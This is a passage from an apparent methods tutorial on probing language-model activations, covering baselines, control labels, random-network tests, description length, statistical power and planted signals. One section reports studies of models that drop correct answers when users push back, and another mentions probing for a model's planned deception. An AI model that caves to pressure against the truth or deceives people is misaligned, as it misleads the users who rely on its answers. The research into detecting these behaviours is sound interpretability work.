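A length baseline uses one number per text, its length. A bag-of-words baseline records how often each word occurs and ignores word order. The researcher fits a penalised logistic regression to these features on the probe's training texts and scores it on the probe's test texts.

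The length baseline has only one feature, so it works well even with 100 texts. The bag-of-words baseline may have thousands, and it has no information about which words are similar. If "furious" occurs in the training texts and "livid" only in the test texts, the bag-of-words baseline can't use "livid", but a language model probably gives the two words similar activations. A probe can then beat the baseline because the model groups synonyms, even if the model computes nothing about the sentence as a whole.

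The average of the model's own input vectors is a tougher baseline because it includes similarities between words. At its best layer, Abdelwahab and colleagues' ambition probe was only five points more accurate than a probe trained on these averages, so most of its success didn't depend on the model processing any context.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, give this comparison a mathematical form. They measure the information that activations $R$ contain about a label $T$, and subtract the information left after a function $c$ has reduced each activation to the identity of its word:

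$$\text{gain} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

They tested BERT on part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. BERT's estimated gain over the word-identity baseline was positive in only five of eleven languages, presumably because most words nearly always have the same part of speech. For grammatical relations between words, BERT beat the baseline in every language, but its activations contained at most 12% more information.

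Pimentel and colleagues also point out that a model computes its activations from the text, so the activations can't contain more information about the label than the text does. An ideal text classifier would therefore do at least as well as any probe. A probe can show that the model makes a concept easier to extract, but this result depends on how simple a text classifier the researcher chooses for comparison. They conclude that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex. With 100 texts, though, a simple probe will often perform best on new texts.

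### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reporting each score relative to two reference points. The floor $F$ is the score that a chosen set of simple features can reach. The ceiling $C$ is the best score possible from the whole input, and the headroom is the gap between them. A probe with score $P$ recovers this share of the headroom:

$$U = \frac{P - F}{C - F}$$

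Garg reanalysed Marks and Tegmark's truth probes, using short sequences of characters and words (n-grams) as the simple features. On statements that compare two numbers, a classifier using only these features scored 0.97 to 0.99 when he trained and tested it on the same dataset, because the wording predicts the label. If all the numbers are below 100, for example, a statement containing "larger than ninety-eight" is almost always false. A truth probe with 99% accuracy on these statements would therefore be very little evidence that it had detected truth.

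The floor, here the n-gram classifier's accuracy, drops sharply when the test statements differ in kind from the training statements. Trained on the number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, the classifier was right 49% of the time, while the published probes reached 97%. Garg sets the ceiling to 1, so the probes' share of the headroom is (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) = 0.94. This result is much better evidence for a truth direction than the near-perfect scores from training and testing on the same dataset.

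In another published result, probes read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations with 94 to 98% accuracy, but an n-gram classifier on the conversation text reached 92 to 98%. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so, as Garg notes, the scores can't show whether the model represents the user.

It also matters how a probe's score compares with the highest score the data allow (the ceiling), because a score can fall when the data become less informative. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several noisy studies and probed them for the studies' total precision. When he made the studies noisier, the share of variance the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's share of the headroom hardly changed, going from 78% to 82%.

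For diluted datasets, the purity formula gives the maximum AUC, which is 0.755 at a purity of 0.3. An AUC of 0.70 is then 78% of the way from chance (0.5) to that maximum. However, a word-count classifier that had learned the marker words in Hai and Li's sentences would reach the same maximum, leaving no room to improve on that baseline.

### Control labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines how much of a probe's score could come from memorising words. The experiments used part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags and activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. The control task assigned a random tag to each distinct word and kept it for every occurrence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. These tags have no linguistic basis, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

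Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the control tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network does barely better than the linear probe on the real tags but is far better at memorising arbitrary ones, which is a good reason to prefer the probe.

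Control labels are easy to confuse with shuffled labels. When a researcher shuffles labels across texts, the label of one text doesn't help predict the label of another, so accuracy on held-out texts stays near chance even for a very flexible probe. A control label stays the same each time its word appears, so the probe can learn it and apply it in new sentences. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, without mentioning word types. A researcher who took that literally would get a control accuracy near 50%, and the "selectivity" would only measure how far the probe's accuracy on the real labels is above chance.

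In most concept datasets, each text occurs once and has one label, so control labels have to be assigned by something that recurs, such as topic, template or writer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position in a model's written reasoning, for probes that predict whether transplanting an activation from that reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, to measure how well the probe can detect position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they were detecting more than position.

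In the running example, a researcher could give each topic a random label, train a probe on those labels and test it on other texts about the same topics. High accuracy would show that the probe can recognise topics. That is a problem only if the real label is related to topic. If every topic has equal numbers of angry and calm texts, recognising the topic doesn't help the probe tell them apart.

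*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that control accuracy doesn't measure only the probe. Its prompt-based probe had 74% accuracy on control tags, about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that activations encode word identity, which is all a control task needs. High control accuracy can therefore mean that the probe memorises well or that the activations make words easy to tell apart. This fits Hewitt and Liang's results, in which the same linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second, where they suggest word identity is harder to read. Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same activations, and it needs more care when the activations differ.

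### Untrained networks

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More than Translation Does*, compared networks trained for language modelling, translation and two other tasks by how well probes could predict grammatical labels from them. According to Hewitt and Liang, probes with plenty of training data predicted parts of speech almost as accurately from untrained networks as from trained ones, but probes with less data did significantly better on the trained networks.

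This would be expected if an untrained network mainly preserves word identity. With enough labelled sentences, nearly every test word appears in the probe's training data, so the probe can learn its usual tag. When there are few sentences, many test words are new, and only a trained network gives them activations similar to those of words in the training data. A small dataset may therefore show the benefit of training more clearly than a large one. But even Hewitt and Liang's smallest training set, about 1% of their data, had 400 sentences and nearly 10,000 labelled words.

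*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with untrained networks into a significance test. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" brain regions because they had not corrected for multiple comparisons. To test a probe, a researcher randomises the network's weights many times, repeats the whole probing analysis on each random network, and counts how many score at least as well as the trained one. The count is then used as in a permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffled labels.

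The paper applies the test to three tasks, with 100 random networks for each:

- **Film reviews, positive or negative.** The probes used BERT's activations, averaged over each of 1,000 sentences. Every layer beat guessing by a wide margin. No layer was significantly better than the randomised networks, although the later layers came closer.
- **Parts of speech.** With 500 sentences, every BERT layer again beat a simple baseline, but only the middle layers beat the randomised networks, and by much less.
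- **Locations of places.** The probes predicted latitude and longitude from place names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. Here the random networks kept the trained word vectors. Those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance, roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing. The trained model's final layers were about 25 standard deviations above the randomised ones.

The film-review result shows that an untrained network can give a score far above 50%, even with ten times as many texts as in the running example. It is a null result and doesn't show that BERT fails to represent sentiment.

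Researchers have to decide which weights to randomise. Randomising all of them tests whether training helped at all, while keeping the trained word vectors tests whether the later layers add anything to the words' learned meanings. The paper also suggests randomly rotating the activations at the probed layer as an alternative that needs less compute. This can't work for many linear probes, because a difference-in-means probe, or a logistic regression with the usual penalty on squared weights, rotates with the activations and gives exactly the same score.

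### Are random networks too strong a baseline?

People express many concepts through particular words. For example, "furious" often makes anger obvious, and a random network's activations still carry information about which words appear in the text. This arguably makes the comparison unfair, because a trained model might have a real anger direction and still score no higher than the random network.

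*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that failing to beat random networks doesn't mean the information is absent, but argues that a comparison with guessing doesn't separate structure the model computes from structure already in the input. The quantity of interest is how much the trained model adds.

Equal probe accuracy on an untrained network is a good objection to the claim that a model has learned a concept. It is a weaker reason to dismiss a direction, because probes can reach the same accuracy on two networks in different ways. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on an untrained layer above ELMo's trained word vectors. But selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one, so the probe on the trained layer probably relied less on recognising individual words.

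Using different words for the concept in the test texts can separate the two cases. If the training texts express anger with words like "furious" and the test texts use words like "livid" instead, a fully random network can't connect them, and its accuracy should fall to about 50% (unless other words also differ between the classes). A probe on the trained model can still succeed. The comparison with averaged input vectors remains necessary because they also relate the two sets of words.

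The objection matters less to someone who just wants to flag angry messages. An accurate probe is useful for that, though word counts take less compute if they are equally accurate.

### Description length

Probe accuracy often differs little between real and control labels, or between trained and untrained networks. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Transmission takes fewer bits when the probe predicts the labels more accurately and learns to do so from fewer examples.

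Their online code works in blocks. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without any compression. Both sides then fit the same probe to those labels and use its predicted probabilities to encode the next block, refit on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total length is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_i\big(\text{labels } t_i+1 \text{ to } t_{i+1}\big)$$

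where $p_i$ is the probability that the probe fitted to the first $t_i$ labels gives to the correct labels in the next block.

The total code length summarizes a learning curve in one number. Suppose the running example's 100 training texts arrive in blocks that end at 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the concept has a separation of 3 with an effective dimension of 100. If the probe's probabilities are well calibrated, encoding the labels takes about 10, 7.5, 19 and 23 bits for the four blocks, or about 59 in total, compared with 100 bits without a probe. With a separation of 1, the total is about 99 bits, because the probe learns too little from earlier blocks to predict later labels much better than chance.

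The length can also be used to test against chance. If the labels are independent coin tosses unrelated to the activations, the probability of saving $k$ bits or more is at most $2^{-k}$, so a saving of 4.3 bits is significant at the 5% level. The test needs no correction for shared training texts, because each probe predicts only labels it hasn't seen.

Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo's word vectors before the model adds context. The probe was 93.7% accurate on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% accurate on control tags, so selectivity was negative. This can happen because a word's control tag is always the same, even when its real tag depends on the sentence. The online code still took only 173 kilobits for the real tags, compared with 302 for the control tags, because the probe needed far more examples to learn arbitrary tags. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher on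 the control tags in eight, but the description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

They also compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the word vectors. Part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% on the first trained layer and 95.7% on the random one. The code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits, compared with 462 for the word vectors alone. Even random layers helped a lot, because they mix in information about neighbouring words.

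These experiments used hundreds of thousands of labelled words or more. With 100 texts, the result depends on the order of the texts, and a few overconfident mistakes can dominate it. A probe that gives the correct label a probability of 1% adds 6.6 bits to the total for that label alone. A heavy penalty on the weights and averaging over several random orders both help, but averaging can't remove the effect of which texts the researcher happened to collect.

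### The difference between two noisy scores

With a small sample, it is harder to show that a concept direction beats a good baseline than that it beats chance, because the gap is smaller and the baseline's score also has sampling error.

Suppose a probe labels 75 of the running example's 100 test texts correctly, and a bag-of-words classifier labels 65 correctly. The probe is 25 points, or five standard errors, above chance, but only 10 points above the bag-of-words baseline. If the two classifiers had been scored on different sets of 100 texts, the difference would have a standard error of 6.4 points, so the 10-point gap would not be significant.

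Scoring both on the same texts helps, because some texts are easy or hard for both. With $d$ (the share of texts that only one classifier gets right) and $g$ (the accuracy gap) as in the earlier formula for McNemar's test, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d - g^2}{n}}$$

With $d = 0.20$, the standard error is 4.4 points, so the gap is about 2.3 standard errors. Detecting a gap of this size with 80% power takes about 160 shared texts with McNemar's test, or about 330 per classifier if they are tested on separate texts. The classifiers should also share their training texts, so that an unusually good training sample helps both.

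Pairing helps less with selectivity. Whether a probe gets a text's real label right is mostly unrelated to whether it gets an unrelated control label right, so the errors don't cancel. Researchers can instead average the results over many sets of control labels, which removes most of the control's noise. Similarly, they can average over many randomly initialised networks. Neither kind of averaging reduces the noise in the real probe's score.

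Dividing by a small headroom magnifies the noise. Suppose the simple features set a floor of 90% and the probe reaches 95% on the same 100 texts, with nine texts that only one of the two methods gets right. The probe appears to recover half of the headroom, but it made five errors and the simple features made ten, and with so few errors an approximate 95% interval for the share runs from −0.15 to 0.78. When the headroom is this small, it is better to report the two error counts or find test texts on which the simple features fail.

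Abdelwahab and colleagues could measure the five-point gap between their ambition probe and the averaged word vectors because they had thousands of test texts. Detecting that gap with 80% power would take more than 300 test texts, even if the two classifiers disagreed on only 10% of them.

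## What studies that found no direction can establish

Suppose the probe in the running example labels 52 of the 100 test texts correctly, seven below the threshold of 59. The model may have no direction for the concept, or it may have one that 100 training texts were too few to find. We can't tell which from the score, but the score does limit how strong an undetected direction could be.

### The strongest direction that a score of 52% allows

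A 95% confidence interval for the probe's true accuracy runs from about 42% to 62% (61.5% before rounding). The interval describes the fitted probe, whose direction may be mostly noise. Solving the accuracy formula for $s$ converts it into a limit on the true direction. If $z$ is the number for which $\Phi(z)$ equals the probe's accuracy, then

$$s^2 = 2z^2 + 2z\sqrt{z^2 + \frac{4D}{n}}$$

At the upper end of the interval, $z$ is 0.29. With 100 training texts and an effective dimension of 4,096, this puts the upper limit on $s$ at 2.8. A direction that strong would classify about 92% of texts correctly, so the null result rules out very little. With an effective dimension of 50, the limit is $s = 1.0$, or 69% of texts, so the null result rules out all but weak directions.

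| Effective dimension | Limit from 100 training and 100 test texts, 52 correct | Limit from 1,000 training and 1,000 test texts, 520 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 56% |
| 50 | 69% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 64% |
| 4,096 | 92% | 70% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 87% |

Adding training texts helps about as much as adding test texts. At an effective dimension of 4,096, ten times as many training texts would lower the limit from 92% to 79%, and ten times as many test texts would instead lower it to 82%. These limits are approximate because the formula assumes unpaired texts and averages over training samples.

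The answer depends heavily on $D$, and measurements of real models give only some guidance. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured the participation ratio of Llama-3.1-8B's activations on 240 texts. It was about 10 at the control token just before the model's reply, 97 at the last token of the request, and 27 for averages over the request.

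$D$ also depends on the concept's direction. It equals the participation ratio only if the variance along that direction matches the variance-weighted average over the axes. If the variance were a tenth of that average, a $D$ of 27 would become 2,700. An effective dimension of 50 is plausible for a concept whose direction has high variance, but far too low for one whose direction has little variance.

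### Equivalence tests and the smallest effect of interest

An ordinary test assumes that the probe performs at chance. An equivalence test instead assumes that the true effect is at least as large as the smallest effect of interest, which the researcher chooses before seeing the data. The researcher concludes that the effect is smaller only if the data contradict this assumption. The general version sets both a lower and an upper limit on the effect, but with probes usually only the upper limit matters.

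Suppose the smallest accuracy of interest is 60%. On 100 test texts, a probe with that accuracy would get 52 or fewer right 6.4% of the time, so a score of 52 does not exclude 60% accuracy at the 5% level, but a score of 51 does. If the probe is guessing, it has a 62% chance of scoring low enough to exclude 60% accuracy. The researchers would need about 150 test texts to raise that chance to 80%.

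A limit on the fitted probe's accuracy is useful to someone who plans to use that probe, but for a claim about the model, the smallest effect of interest should describe the strength of the true direction, for example $s = 2$. At an effective dimension of 50, a direction that strong would give the fitted probe about 79% accuracy, so a score of 52 correct answers clearly rules it out. At 4,096, it would give only 56%, and 23% of such studies would score 52 or less, so the null result is very weak evidence against the direction.

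Researchers have to fix the smallest effect of interest in advance, because otherwise they could choose one that their data happen to exclude. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), which uses language models to predict brain activity, had no preregistered smallest effect, so it reports which effects its intervals exclude and makes no formal claim of equivalence.

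Another useful number is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a stated power. A study can still detect smaller effects, but with lower power. In the running example, the minimum detectable effect at 80% power is $s = 2.9$ at an effective dimension of 4,096 and $s = 1.1$ at 50. It also depends on what counts as an independent observation. In *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026), a study of a deepfake detector, the minimum detectable effect at 80% power was 0.9 AUC points when the calculation pooled the results for individual videos, but 1.5 points when each of the three training runs per condition counted once.

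### When a Bayes factor helps

A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Unlike an ordinary $p$-value, it can support the hypothesis that accuracy is at chance. But the hypothesis that the concept has a direction doesn't predict any particular accuracy, so the researcher has to specify which accuracies are likely if the direction exists.

The result can depend on which accuracies are assumed to be likely if the direction exists. If every accuracy from 50% to 100% is equally likely, 52 correct answers out of 100 favour guessing by a factor of 5.7. If only accuracies from 50% to 60% are likely, the factor is 1.2, which is almost no evidence. The wider range fits the result less well because it puts most of its probability on accuracies above 60%, which nobody may have expected from 100 training texts.

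A Bayes factor is most useful when a pilot study or another model suggests a realistic range of accuracies. Researchers can then keep adding test texts until the evidence clearly favours one hypothesis. Without such a range, the inverted bound is easier to interpret.

### A search for capitulation in eight models

Language models often abandon a correct answer when the user objects. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction that predicts this. They took 568 trivia questions and kept those that each model first answered correctly. The user then objected by expressing doubt, citing an authority, expressing distress or mentioning what other people think, with five wordings of each. Another language model judged whether the tested model kept its correct answer or switched to a wrong one.

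Aamir and Bin Adil could fit the direction only on questions that produced both episodes that held and episodes that flipped, which left 17 to 84 matched questions per model. For each question, they subtracted the mean activation of the episodes that held from the mean of those that flipped, at the last token before the second reply. They then averaged these differences over questions. To score the direction, they left out one question at a time and refitted the direction on the rest.

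They decided in advance that the AUC had to reach 0.70 and exceed the average AUC from 20 within-question shuffles by at least two standard deviations.

| Model | Matched questions | Best-layer AUC | Shuffle threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | 0.686 | Underpowered |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | 0.580 | Significant, below 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66 | 0.617 | 0.572 | Significant, below 0.70 |
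| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 | 0.778 | 0.574 | Above 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61 | 0.720 | 0.618 | Above 0.70 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 84 | 0.569 | 0.559 | Significant, below 0.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84 | 0.655 | 0.603 | Significant, below 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 | 0.710 | 0.602 | Above 0.70 |

The Qwen-0.5B result has a higher AUC than four results that beat their thresholds. It missed its own threshold because scores from 17 questions vary widely, so we can learn almost nothing about the model from it. By contrast, the four significant results below 0.70 suggest a weak signal, which the researchers considered too weak to use.

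Two of these classifications are fragile. Qwen-0.5B missed its threshold by 0.008 and Llama-1B passed by 0.010, but Aamir and Bin Adil found that processing the questions in a different order moved thresholds by up to 0.02. Twenty shuffles also give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

The reported AUC also comes from the best of each model's 16 to 48 layers, but the threshold appears to be set for a single layer. Aamir and Bin Adil applied the maximum-statistic correction only when they scanned attention heads. If the shuffled scores follow a bell curve centred on 0.5, treating all layers as independent would raise the thresholds of the seven significant models to between 0.58 and 0.68. Only Llama-1B would fall below its new threshold, although Qwen-3B and Llama-3B would pass by less than 0.01. The maximum-statistic correction would probably raise the thresholds less.

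A score below 0.70 also doesn't rule out a true AUC of 0.70. The study gives no confidence intervals for the AUCs, but the spread of the shuffled scores roughly indicates their sampling error. It implies one-sided 95% upper limits of about 0.62 for Llama-1B, 0.68 for Qwen-3B, 0.70 for Qwen-1.5B, 0.74 for Llama-3B and 0.83 for Qwen-0.5B. Only the limits for Llama-1B and Qwen-3B clearly exclude a true AUC of 0.70.

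A model that failed could still contain a direction good enough to pass, because the true direction could be better than the fitted one. If each of Qwen-1.5B's 61 matched questions counts as two independent texts, its fitted direction's AUC of 0.632 corresponds to a true direction with an AUC of about 0.67 if the effective dimension is 10, and about 0.73 if it is 50.

The positive results also have a weakness, because each question had only one episode per type of objection. A flip and a hold on the same question therefore always followed different types. If one type causes more flips, a probe can predict flips partly from the wording of the objection. Aamir and Bin Adil noticed that many attention heads exceeded their shuffle thresholds in the first layer, where the model could not yet have worked out much about its reply. They fitted directions within each type of objection and found positive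 cosines between all of them, which suggests that wording isn't the whole explanation. Scoring a classifier that is given only the type of objection would measure how much the wording explains.

### Does removing the direction change behaviour?

Aamir and Bin Adil next removed the direction from the activations at every layer and counted flips on held-out questions. In Qwen-7B, the flip rate fell by 4.8 percentage points (95% interval −8.3 to −1.2). In Qwen-1.5B it fell by 2.1 points (−5.9 to +2.1), and in Llama-8B it rose by 1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8).

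They conclude that the two weaker directions had no effect. The Llama-8B result supports this reasonably well because its interval excludes a drop of 4.8 points, though 13% of the replies in that test degenerated into repetition. The Qwen-1.5B interval includes a drop of 4.8 points, so it doesn't show that the Qwen-1.5B direction matters less than the Qwen-7B one. Reblitz-Richardson warns against this kind of comparison, because a difference in statistical power can look like a difference between models.

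Even a precise null result from removing one direction is limited evidence, because the model may hold the same information in other directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a case where removing a probe's direction affected behaviour but did not erase the information. Fitting a new probe after the removal would detect the remaining information.

Qwen-14B had a lower AUC than the smaller Qwen-7B, 0.720 against 0.778. Aamir and Bin Adil suggest that the direction may have been less precise because Qwen-14B rarely gave in, which left 123 flips and 61 matched questions. By the accuracy formula, going from 75 questions to 61 would lower the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02. The gap is smaller than one standard error of the difference, so it may be chance. Aamir and Bin Adil deferred the test of removing the direction from Qwen-14B because of their spending limit.

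### What a perfect positive control proves

Aamir and Bin Adil used the same analysis to distinguish prompts that contained an objection from prompts that did not. This positive control had an AUC of 1.000 in every model. They argue that each failure to find a usable capitulation direction is therefore a "measured absence".

The control would have failed if the researchers had recorded the wrong activations or mixed up the labels, so it rules out those explanations. But the distinction it tests is very easy, because an extra user message changes a prompt's length and format as well as its meaning. The control also passed in Qwen-0.5B, where Aamir and Bin Adil call their capitulation result underpowered.

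The formula gives a rough estimate of the gap between the control and the concept. Suppose that 75 matched questions count as 150 independent texts and that all 1,536 dimensions of Qwen-1.5B are equally noisy. A control with $s = 8$ would have an expected AUC of 1.000. A concept with $s = 2$ would have an expected AUC of 0.66, although its true direction has an AUC of 0.92. At an effective dimension of 50, a concept with $s = 1$ would have an expected AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.76 for its true direction. Both concepts would score below 0.70 even though the control scored perfectly.

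The researchers' earlier study, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), also shows that a null result can change with a larger, more varied dataset. With 40 matched questions, Llama-1B had an AUC of 0.548, below the threshold of 0.581, and the control again scored 1.000. The researchers called this a powered null. With 84 questions and more varied wording, the AUC barely changed, to 0.569, but it was now above the threshold, which had fallen to 0.559, so a result that had looked like chance now looked like a weak signal.

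Elsewhere in the earlier study, the researchers claim only that they found no single linear direction of usable strength with the model sizes, token and sample sizes they used. In their pilot with 13 questions, the AUC fell from 0.81 on the training texts to 0.53 when they held out whole questions.

*Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) reports the same problem in physiological recordings. One analysis found no effect and its controls passed, but a later power calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. The paper recommends calculating power from the measured covariance, because using a nominal effect size can make the estimate of the required sample size wrong by a factor of ten.

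A control can fail even when the main analysis seems to work. Reblitz-Richardson measured how far various directions lay within a set of "moral" directions in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. At the token just before the reply, held-out moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, but random directions could reach 0.557. A low score at that token was therefore not evidence that a direction was unrelated to morality.

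### How to plant a signal of the right strength

For a weak concept, a better control is to add a weak artificial difference to real activations and count how often the analysis detects it.

1. Choose the smallest separation of interest, such as $s = 1$.
2. Shuffle the real labels, keeping pairs and topics together as in the permutation test, so that they no longer carry any real signal.
3. Choose a direction and measure the standard deviation of the activations along it within each class.
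4. Shift every positive text by half the target separation along the direction, and every negative text by the same amount the other way. If only some real texts would express the concept, shift only that fraction.
5. Run the complete analysis, including the choice of layer and penalty, and record whether it reports a finding.
6. Repeat with new shuffles and directions a few hundred times. Then repeat the whole exercise at other strengths, including zero.

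The direction chosen for a planted signal matters because it determines the effective dimension. Planting signals only along the axes of greatest variation would make the analysis look more sensitive than it is. The researcher should also use directions along which activations vary little and, if possible, directions already found for related concepts. If the study searches several layers, the planted signal should appear in as many of them as a real one plausibly would.

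For the running example, the formula predicts roughly these results:

| Planted $s$ | Accuracy of the true direction | Found, effective dimension 4,096 | Found, effective dimension 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 5% | 15% |
| 1 | 69% | 8% | 70% |
| 2 | 84% | 31% | Nearly always |
| 3 | 93% | 85% | Nearly always |

If the method detected the planted signals at $s = 1$ in 70% of runs, a null result would be moderate evidence against a real signal of that strength. If it detected them in only 8%, the null result should be described as "underpowered", as Hai and Li also recommend for results below their detection threshold.

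### Published uses of planted signals

In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) planted signals in a study of whether the route an image takes through a classifier contains information about the classifier's errors beyond what its outputs reveal. On data with no such information, a common comparison of two neural-network probes showed a gain in 51.3% of tests. Choosing the final version of each probe by its predicted probabilities instead of its accuracy eliminated these false positives.

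The repaired comparison then looked reliable, but it missed a planted signal of 0.005 nats in all 20 attempts in each of two settings. (A predictor that is right 55% of the time carries about 0.005 nats of information about a balanced label.) A conditional permutation test found the signal in 11 of 20 attempts in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other, with one false positive in 40 attempts without a signal. A null result from the repaired comparison would have been very weak evidence that no signal was present, and a control with an obvious signal might not have revealed that the comparison missed small ones.

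*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reliably detected planted signals only once their strength reached 0.710, while the real measurements scored 0.092 on the same scale. Its null result therefore rules out only linear signals like the planted ones, and only if they are almost eight times as strong as the observed signal or stronger. *SignalAudit-QD* (2026) tested whether outside data improve forecasts of AI-related queries. It recovered a planted effect of 2.0 points but not effects of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0.

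Planting signals in simulated activations is less convincing. *Excess Separability* simulated its test for benchmark contamination and estimated 80% power for a difference of one to two accuracy points. The simulated texts differed only in ways the method could measure, so the simulations missed the baseline variation that later undid the paper's one significant result. Simulation is still useful before an experiment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) simulated each main statistic with and without a planted effect before running any model, and checked that the statistic grew with the size of the effect.

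Researchers can also train a model to have the property they are looking for. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tests whether models can report changes made to their own activations. It includes a model trained to report them, which lets researchers check the whole procedure from the change to the scored report. Such a model may have a stronger signal than an ordinary one, so this check doesn't replace planting weak signals.

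### A probe that could not read the labels

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for information about options that a model considers but doesn't take. Gemma-4-31B read descriptions of small maps in which actions A and B led along separate branches to different rewards, and named the better action. A probe applied just before the answer had to identify, from six candidates, the second state on the branch the model would not choose.

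The test set contained 293 pairs of related maps from 200 families. A pair counted as a success only if the probe was right on both maps, so guessing would succeed on about 2.8% of pairs. The preregistered rule required the probe to beat four baselines. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of pairs and beat only one baseline, which scored zero. A baseline that used simple features of the text and the model's choice scored 19.5%.

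The study met its preregistered minimum of 180 pairs and 100 families. But a follow-up found that the probe could not identify even the state names printed in the prompt. The probe compared the model's activation with fixed vectors for the candidate names, which did not account for where the names appeared on the map. Ordinary linear probes on the same activations identified the model's choice with 97 to 100% accuracy, so a control that used them would have passed and missed the fault. Adding more pairs would only have given a more precise measurement of the failure.

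Sion replaced the fixed vectors with the model's activations at each name. The new probe identified the unchosen state on up to 82% of individual maps, but this result was also ambiguous because there were only two states at that level, so a probe could identify the chosen one and pick the other. A control that did this succeeded on 81.8% of pairs, and the probe on 68.8%.

For the next experiment, Sion gave the unchosen branch two continuations, one leading to a reward and one to a dead end, and swapped them between the two maps in a pair. Guessing now gave 50%, and the first attempt scored 47.9%. Sion called this result inconclusive rather than a null because a control task, picking out the first state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates, reached only 39.9%, well below the 80% the plan required.

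The control's score rose steadily from 39% with about 218 training maps to 75% with 852, and reached 88.6% after a further extension. The improved probe identified the continuation of the chosen branch with 75.6% accuracy and that of the unchosen branch with 52.1% accuracy (interval 48.0% to 55.7%).

This null result is far more informative than the first. The chosen-branch control was a similar kind of task and only moderately easy, so a signal of comparable strength for the unchosen branch would very probably have appeared. A weak signal remains possible. Sion estimated that a test with 600 families would have only about 35% power to confirm a two-point advantage, and did not run it. On the same assumptions, 80% power would require close to 2,000 families.

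### Explanations that more texts cannot rule out

A narrow interval around chance rules out a usable linear direction in the activations that the researchers tested. At least four explanations for this result would remain possible however many texts were added.

A study may find no direction because the model encodes the concept nonlinearly. Suppose two coordinates have the same sign when a text is angry and opposite signs when it is calm, and each averages zero in both classes. The true difference in means is then zero, so collecting more texts would not help. A probe that multiplies the coordinates would find the concept. In *Refit the Probe*, a small neural network did barely better than a linear probe at the layers that mattered. But linear probes already worked there, so this is weak evidence about concepts on which they fail. More flexible probes also need more texts, which makes a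 null result from a small nonlinear probe hard to interpret.

A study may find no direction because the information is at another layer or token. Reblitz-Richardson swapped harmful content out of requests by changing Llama-3.1-8B's activations. The swap at layers 8, 12 and 14 shifted the model's tendency to refuse, but at layer 16 it had almost no effect, apparently because the answer was already determined by then. Testing only layer 16 would have suggested that the content didn't matter. In Sion's maps, accuracy for the unchosen branch was 70.3% when the differing rules came before the candidate names in the prompt, and near chance when they came after.

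A study may find no direction because its texts never evoke the concept. A hundred stories about liars might not lead a model to plan a lie, so a probe trained on them could fail even if the model has a direction for its own deception. Planted signals can't expose this problem, because the researcher adds them whether or not the texts evoke the concept. Checking the model's behaviour first can help. Sion abandoned Qwen3-4B before any probing because it chose the better action on only 56% of the easier maps, and a model that can't follow a map is a poor choice for studying rejected paths.

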